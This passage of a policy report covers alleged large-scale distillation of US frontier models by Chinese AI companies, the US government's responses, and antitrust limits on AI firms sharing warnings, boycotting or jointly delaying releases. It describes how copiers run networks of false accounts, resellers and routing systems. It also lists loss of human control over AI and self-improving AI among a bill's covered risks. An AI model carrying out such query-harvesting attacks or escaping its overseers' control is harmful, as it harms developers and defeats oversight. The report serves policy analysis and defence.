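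On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its staff abroad to warn other governments about copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Just Security argues that the US needs foreign help because some of the networks that supply false accounts operate outside China.

In June the president signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One paragraph orders the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together and helping to vet staff. The officials had 120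 days, until late October at the latest. Unlike NSTM-4, this order has a deadline and names the people responsible, but sharing intelligence is optional, so they can decide whether any particular company receives it.

### The July accusation and the September advisory

In April Kratsios blamed unnamed foreign entities, and in July he named Moonshot over its alleged use of Fable. The accusation was official but had no legal effect by itself. Kratsios did not have to persuade a judge, and Moonshot had no hearing at which to respond. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

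Kratsios's words still had political effects. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3 had brought a year of unresolved policy arguments into a single news cycle. Within a week, Chinese state media were responding to possible penalties, in articles such as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that six Chinese companies had obtained billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the allegations against each company.

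| Company | American models it allegedly copied | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, and Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work, reasoning and agent tasks |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for programming and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Improving Qwen at customer service and agent tasks |
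| MiniMax | Claude, including Claude Code, and Gemini | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 at programming and agent tasks |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing its models' reasoning |

The agencies say the campaigns form the core of these companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". This is a much stronger claim than saying the companies copied, and a list of copied models does not establish it. The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that people often cite as the cost of training DeepSeek's V3, because it leaves out the cost of copied data. That objection is reasonable if DeepSeek used such data, but DeepSeek would have paid far less for the data than Anthropic and OpenAI spent building the models that produced it.

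The advisory adds that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and offer no direct evidence that Beijing ordered or coordinated the copying. Penalties on individual companies may change their behaviour if Beijing only tolerates the copying, but a company acting on Beijing's orders might have to continue despite them.

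The agencies describe several warning signs that a single request would not reveal:

- accounts with similar registration and payment details that switch frequently between models;
- thousands or even millions of requests on a single topic;
- pools of employees' premium subscriptions whose work someone has divided evenly among them, a method that the agencies attribute to StepFun;
- central systems that choose the cheapest route to each American model and automatically strip out information about who is asking.

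The last of these suggests that copiers treat access to American models as an ordinary supply, like electricity. When a reseller raises its prices or a company closes some accounts, the system sends the requests through another route.

Some of the agencies' advice is conventional, such as limiting how many requests an account can send and testing defences with simulated attacks. They also recommend giving suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, for example by having the model reason less deeply. A copier who noticed the change could move to another account. The agencies say companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

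This exception is hard to apply because the company must first know which heavy users are researchers. Suppose it suspects 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are innocent. Telling all 1,000 would alert the 900 copiers, but telling none would leave 100 honest customers paying full price for worse answers, with no reason to appeal. SecureWorld adds that, with the advice now public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether it applies to them. Anthropic had already announced in June that it would place hidden limits on some uses of Fable, but after September a company could cite a government recommendation for such measures.

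### Sanctions, export rules and bills in Congress

The government has not publicly punished a Chinese developer for distillation in the way supporters of tougher measures want. Their first choice is usually the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American exports. As of mid-October, Commerce had not added any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still called for such listings.

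| Measure | Target | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation | Approved by a House committee in April; supporters still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November |
| Bill for federal guidance on distillation | Distillation | Proposed in October |
| Commerce Department rule on remote use of chips | Chinese companies' computing power | In force since 19 November |
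| Three bills on chip exports | Chips and the machines that make them | Cleared on 3 December to join the annual defence bill |

The first bill, H.R. 8283, would start by giving the government 180 days to identify the foreign entities that copied American models and the networks that supplied them with false accounts. The government would have to publish their names on a list of attackers, assess how the copiers worked and how much damage the copying did, and report to Congress every year for three years. Just Security, which supports the bill, thinks this could answer Chinese complaints about missing evidence, since the public debate has so far relied heavily on accusations by the companies that were copied.

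A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each copier to the Entity List. The president could also block a copier's property under US control, which would stop Americans from doing business with it. Just Security argues that making this optional gives the president something to bargain with, because a developer that stopped copying could escape punishment. But a developer will also consider how likely the penalty is. If copying is worth $50 million to it and a blocking order would cost it $200 million, the threat would deter it only if the chance of an order were above 25%, where the expected cost exceeds the gain.

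Zhipu's case is another reason to doubt that the Entity List would end copying. Commerce put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 over its alleged links to China's military. The September advisory accuses it of copying GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released later. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but a reseller could still provide answers from American models.

Penalties would also affect Americans. Just Security reports that industry groups worry about the work cloud companies would have to do to check their customers. A blocking order could raise difficult questions for American businesses that have built products on a Chinese developer's open-weight models, even if the licence allows it. Such models are already widely used, according to a November report by two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees' investigators questioned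 Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming software company Anysphere.

The October bill is milder. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidance on these attacks. Another proposal concerned cooperation between the companies. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the defence bill.

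The government has moved faster to restrict chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule. Previously, a Chinese developer could rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia, without importing them. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if the data centre that uses them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

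The rule does not mention a developer's conduct, so officials can apply it without proving copying. It also punishes Chinese companies equally, whether or not they copied. Its effect on distillation is indirect, because copiers need chips to train on a model's answers but not to collect them. IAPS had argued after the April memorandum that policy on distillation should take account of copiers' need for chips. DeepSeek's recent experience supports this argument. According to Lawfare, it tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Chinese chips, failed, and went back to American ones, which significantly delayed the release.

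The bills that leaders in Congress agreed to attach to the defence bill would make some of these restrictions harder to reverse. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also covers remote access, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The others deal with tracking exported chips and with chip-making machines. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December.

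### Information from the government to the companies

For much of this dispute, information went mainly from the companies to the government. OpenAI wrote to Congress, and Anthropic gave indicators to the authorities. The September advisory is the clearest public example of the government sharing information in return, as it had promised in NSTM-4. Any AI company could use the advisory, including those outside the Forum.

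Some of its contents, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, seem to have come from the companies. Anthropic already knew about the switch, but the information may have been useful to Google or a smaller developer. Other details, such as how Chinese developers compare the prices of different routes, would be difficult for any one American company to discover from its own records. The government can add most by supplying details like these, because its agencies can gather intelligence abroad and combine reports from several companies.

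Current account names and network addresses would have to be shared privately, since copiers can also read public advisories. The partnerships ordered in June could provide a way to do this, and H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel for companies to report to the government. The amount of intelligence that agencies have privately given AI companies is not public. The House committees evidently wanted agencies to share more, since their 20 November report included a set of recommendations headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses".

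## May competitors lawfully work together on this?

Under the law on agreements between competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can probably warn each other about false accounts. Jointly refusing to serve a customer would be risky, and jointly delaying model releases could well be illegal. The White House promised in an April 2026 memorandum to help AI companies coordinate against copying, but a memorandum cannot change the law. A bill that has been before Congress since July would protect the warnings and, on certain conditions, the delays.

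### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill can't buy from another. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the two ways courts usually decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

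Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or "per se", such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. Competitors who make such an agreement cannot defend it by showing that they meant well. If three bakeries agree to charge $4 a loaf, they break the law even if $4 is a fair price. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If the bakeries agree to warn each other about customers who pay with forged cheques, a court would look at how the warnings affect competition and would probably find no harm.

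Safety is a weak defence under either approach. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether low bids were dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could expect a similar ruling if they defended a joint delay by saying it prevented cyberattacks.

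Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company acting alone can usually refuse a customer or hold back a product. Felstead illustrates this with OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If OpenAI only stopped competing, it might be acting alone. But the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two could then have an agreement to produce less.

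The Justice Department can prosecute executives who fix prices, and customers who win a private antitrust lawsuit receive three times their loss. If several companies agreed to a three-month delay of a model worth an extra $5 a month to each of 10 million subscribers, the subscribers would lose $150 million and the companies could owe them $450 million.

### Why the companies are unsure

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published general guidelines on how competitors could work together. The guidelines described "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to harm competition. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated and did not replace them. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

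A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular plan. But the answer often takes months, according to Just Security, and a copier can move to new accounts within days. A company could ask once about a standing procedure for sharing indicators, then use the procedure whenever it found a new copier. That would work less well for an unforeseen threat that needed a different kind of cooperation.

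Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, encourages joint research by guaranteeing that courts will judge it under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project also face only ordinary damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose a lawsuit. However, the Act suits formal research ventures better than quick messages between security teams, and it does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could extend it to restrictions that reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and with outside review.

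Even a favourable letter from an agency would not stop a customer from suing, or a state from enforcing its own antitrust law. Suppose a warning would save the company that sends it $50,000, and an antitrust suit over the warning would cost that company $100 million. A one-in-2,000 chance of a suit would cancel out the benefit. Other companies would also gain from the warning, but the sender's lawyers have to consider the sender's risk.

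This helps explain why Meserole described the Forum's members as cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often give their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Those remarks were off the record, and Just Security acknowledges that rivalry between the companies is another possible reason. Its article cites no case in which an agency or a court objected to a warning about an AI threat. The evidence shows that lawyers' concerns are enough to prevent some sharing, but it doesn't show that the sharing would be illegal.

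### The precedent from cybersecurity

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on hackers. The Justice Department eased them a little in 2000, when it told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for exchanging such information. In April 2014 the department and the FTC issued a statement for companies generally. They found that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing, and said that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Their main reason was that information about a threat is usually technical and very different from a competitor's prices or business plans.

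Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange indicators of cyber threats, or help each other against those threats, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what companies were allowed to do, but it gave them much more certainty.

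The 2015 Act may already protect some warnings about copying. The network addresses of a copier who breaks through a technical protection look much like ordinary indicators of hacking. But the Act defines a threat as something that could harm the security of a computer system or the information on it, and a copier who collects ordinary answers leaves the system working as before. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A ChatGPT subscriber who saves answers to train a competing model might therefore fall outside it, although a business customer's contract may not count as consumer terms.

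Companies cannot rely on the Act indefinitely either. In February 2026 Congress extended it only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and by mid-November it was again close to expiring.

### What the July bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day. The sponsors presented it mainly as a measure against copying. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as defending against Chinese espionage and other serious threats to national security.

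The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, is broader. It covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them owns, controls or directs, could steal, distil or weaponise an AI model in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI could substantially help someone to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
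- AI could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- People responsible for an AI system could lose much of their ability to monitor it, control it or switch it off.
- AI could improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to a model, either creating a substantial risk of one of these harms or acting for one of the four countries or an organisation it controls.

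Only the first and last mention copying. The last is probably more useful to the companies, because the bill's definition of unauthorised access includes "systematic querying" designed to distil a model. To rely on the first, a company would have to connect the threat to a government, which would be hard if the developer is privately owned and nobody can show that Beijing ordered the copying. Under the last, the company could argue that copying its model, whoever did it, would help someone build a cyber weapon. That would be plausible only for a model that is very good at hacking.

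The company would not have to prove that the accounts it warned about belonged to a Chinese developer, because the bill defines a risk as the *potential* for harm and protects companies that act in good faith to reduce it. Investigators often don't know who is behind a group of accounts when a warning would be most useful.

The protection covers both exchanges of information or assistance and agreements to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. In either case, companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serves another purpose. A company that warns others about copiers may also hope to protect its sales. The definition appears to concern parts of the action rather than its side effects, so a message containing only account details might qualify even if the sender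 hoped to keep some customers. A message that also included what those customers pay would be much harder to defend. The bill gives no percentage for "insubstantial", so courts would have to decide what counts.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely for the required purpose. As in most civil cases, they would have to show that this was more likely than not. Doing so could require emails and testimony, so even a company that won might spend years in court.

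A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. It could let only its security team open the records, for example. The Forum's agreement already limits members to nine uses of the information. The bill would give them a stronger reason to enforce those limits, because a recipient that didn't enforce them could lose its protection in court.

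The bill would require companies to send the Justice Department a written notice before delaying or limiting a model together, describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need the department's approval or have to wait for a reply. The notice would stay confidential, so customers might never learn why a model was late. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page public summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the notice as necessary "before any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and limits, so companies could exchange warnings without notifying anyone.

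The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. If they proved both, the attorney general could still stop them by showing that their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. The bill does not mention harm to customers as a ground for stopping an agreement that meets its conditions, and it sets no maximum length for a delay.

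### Passing on an indicator

Suppose Anthropic suspects a group of accounts of copying its models. It sends their network addresses and payment details to OpenAI and Google, which each decide for themselves what to do. Under current law, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and find this lawful.

A 1925 Supreme Court case involved a similar exchange. Cement manufacturers sold builders the cement for a particular job at a guaranteed price. When prices rose, some builders pretended to need more than they did and kept the extra cheap cement for other work. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch them. The court held that the manufacturers could share information to prevent fraud, since each remained free to act on it or not.

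A warning is riskier if it includes prices, sales figures or plans for new products, because competitors could use these to coordinate their business. Even a list of accounts may reveal who a company's customers are. The 2015 Act expressly does not permit exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive plans. The new bill's list of forbidden exchanges includes only price and cost information. This might help companies share the names on suspicious accounts, but they would have to rely more on their internal controls.

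The case is harder when the suspected copier is an American startup that uses its own name and wants to compete with Claude. A warning could then damage a future competitor's business by ending its access to the leading models. A court should be more sceptical of this warning than of one about a network of stolen identities. The bill would probably not protect the warning unless the copying created a risk such as help with a cyber weapon.

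### Jointly refusing a customer

If the three companies agreed not to sell to a particular reseller, lawyers would call it a group boycott. In 1985 the Supreme Court indicated that courts should condemn boycotts outright mainly when the participants dominate the market or control something their target needs to compete. A reseller of leading AI models has little to sell without Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, so the companies would be taking a serious risk.

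The reseller's misconduct might not give the companies a legal defense. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold other manufacturers' copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, holding that such an agreement would be illegal even if the copying was illegal too, because competitors may not set up a private system for punishing others.

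The three companies can lawfully reach the same decision if each makes it separately. Suppose Anthropic sends its warning on Monday, and by Wednesday all three have investigated the reseller and closed its accounts. Courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, since sensible companies may respond to the same evidence in the same way. But if OpenAI had written, "We'll close them if you do," the reseller's lawyers would have evidence of an agreement. Each company should therefore record its own reasons, and it must be free to keep the customer.

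The bill would probably leave the risk in place. It states that its part on sharing information does not permit boycotts, price-fixing or dividing up a market. The sponsors' one-page summary goes further and says that boycotts stay illegal. But the bill's rule does not cover the part on delays and limits, which protects agreements to limit the "use" of AI. Companies could argue that cutting off a suspected copier limits who may use a model. A court might reply that Congress cannot have meant to forbid boycotts in one part and allow them in the next. Congress could match the sponsors' summary by applying the ban on boycotts to both parts.

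A government order blocking the reseller's property would avoid the problem, because each company would have to obey it and would not need an agreement with a competitor.

### Jointly delaying a release

The strongest policy argument for a joint delay is that copiers will use whichever model comes out first, so a company that delays alone achieves little. But under antitrust law, an agreement to sell something later is an agreement to produce less for a while. Felstead describes such restrictions on output as classic targets of the Sherman Act, and Just Security accepts that a court might condemn a joint delay outright.

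The companies would prefer a court to use the rule of reason, but even then they would have trouble. Customers would lose access to a better model, and the main benefit would be safety, which the Supreme Court did not accept as a defence from the engineers in 1978. The companies could perhaps argue that the benefit is competitive, because less copying would make it worthwhile to invest in new models. The customers could answer that better safeguards against copying would have protected that investment without a delay.

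Similar problems arise when companies want to give the government more time to test a model. An executive order created a voluntary 30-day review before release. If several companies thought 90 days would be safer, each might fear losing customers if it waited alone, but agreeing to wait together could break antitrust law.

The bill would make the greatest difference to joint delays. After notifying the Justice Department, the companies could delay releasing their models together if their only purpose was to reduce a covered risk. This might be hard to prove, because a delay also lets them keep earning money from older models without having to match a competitor's new one. A 30-day delay based on a list of software flaws that hospitals needed to repair would be easier to defend than one with no end date.

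| Action | Present law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on an indicator | Probably lawful if each recipient decides alone | Clear protection if the companies prove good faith and an exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk |
| Jointly refusing a customer | Risky, and possibly illegal outright | No protection as information sharing; uncertain as a limit on use |
| Jointly delaying a release | Very risky, and possibly illegal outright | Protection if the companies also notify the Justice Department first |

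### The separate dispute over slowing AI down

In September the antitrust debate turned to a much larger proposal when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. The aim was to gain time to make AI safer, a separate goal from preventing copying.

FTC chair Ferguson responded on 15 September, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He thought the regulations would create barriers for new companies, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of combining them with an exemption. He was speaking generally and giving his personal opinion, and did not name Anthropic.

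To illustrate his concern, suppose new safety rules cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% for a startup that earns $50 million. If the rules kept startups out and an exemption let the large companies agree on how fast to improve their models, customers would have little protection from high prices and slow progress.

Others in the administration seem to share his suspicion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. The administration was criticizing that exemption, though, and in April it had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

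Several critics outside government also see the request as self-interested. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" and propose another way to organise talks on safety. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, objected in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies wanted "immunity from laws against collusion", a special regulator and protection from state laws. In her view, they were announcing that their products might cause mass destruction while asking to be exempt from laws that apply to everyone else.

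Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

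The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). These statements suggest that both men wanted to slow down, but to win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies agreed to do so. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), so the four plaintiffs were not yet representing other subscribers.

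The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI, as Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains. Competitors have long been free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. Asking the government to require a delay is therefore much safer legally than agreeing on one among themselves.

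*Buist* supports the companies' claim that the risk of private lawsuits is real. The plaintiffs sued within two weeks of Amodei's proposal, without waiting for the FTC or the Justice Department to act. But the case does not concern warnings about copying, and a ruling against a slowdown would not make those warnings illegal.

### Is an exemption necessary?

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and many wanted antitrust agencies to issue guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which does not name the experts. One suggested working through a standard-setting organisation. Another recalled a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. A third preferred guidance because agencies can change it more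 easily than Congress can change a law, an advantage when the technology develops so quickly.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also believes existing law leaves the companies more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

If existing law allows most cooperation on safety, it should certainly allow a technical warning about false accounts. An exemption would then mainly reassure lawyers, and the agencies could do much of that with a statement like the one from 2014. They have invited public comments on replacing the withdrawn guidelines, and RAND, the Mercatus Center and other groups asked for the new ones to cover AI. Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption for a slowdown, but he voted to keep the old guidelines, so he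 would not necessarily oppose guidance on sharing warnings.

Supporters of the bill reply that guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. They also argue that the bill's conditions would prevent abuse, since companies would have to prove good faith and would remain liable for anything beyond the covered risks. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, supporters include Google, the health sector's information sharing centre and several technology groups. The bill would also protect smaller developers, including those outside the Forum, but the large companies could still leave them out of an exchange because the bill doesn't require anyone to share.

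The supporters' reply is convincing for warnings, because sharing technical details about false accounts gives companies little opportunity to raise prices, and the threat of triple damages could deter this useful sharing. It is less convincing for agreements to delay the release of models, which directly reduce what customers can buy. Once the companies had proved their purpose, the Justice Department could stop such a delay only on security grounds.

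Ferguson was discussing a different proposal, but his concern also applies to this bill's provision on delays, which covers development and training as well as release. The risks it covers include AI that escapes human control or improves itself. Companies could therefore use the bill to justify the kind of slowdown Amodei wanted, although its sponsors promoted it as a defence against Chinese copying. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Latta offered, was narrower. It protected exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating strategies on delays, whereas the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay.

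Congress could pass the part on sharing information first and leave joint delays for later. The companies could then exchange warnings with more confidence, and anyone who wanted a joint delay would have to argue for it separately.

### The position in December 2026

The bill is not law, and there is no sign that it has moved beyond its first stage. The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an early record, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version.

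Its supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the bill earlier in the year. But the three AI-related bills that congressional leaders cleared on 3 December for inclusion were all about chips.

The agencies had not issued guidance on cooperation over AI security by August, according to Just Security, and the Chamber's experts were still calling for it in mid-November. So in early December the companies were relying on general antitrust law, the temporary 2015 Act and their own lawyers' judgement.
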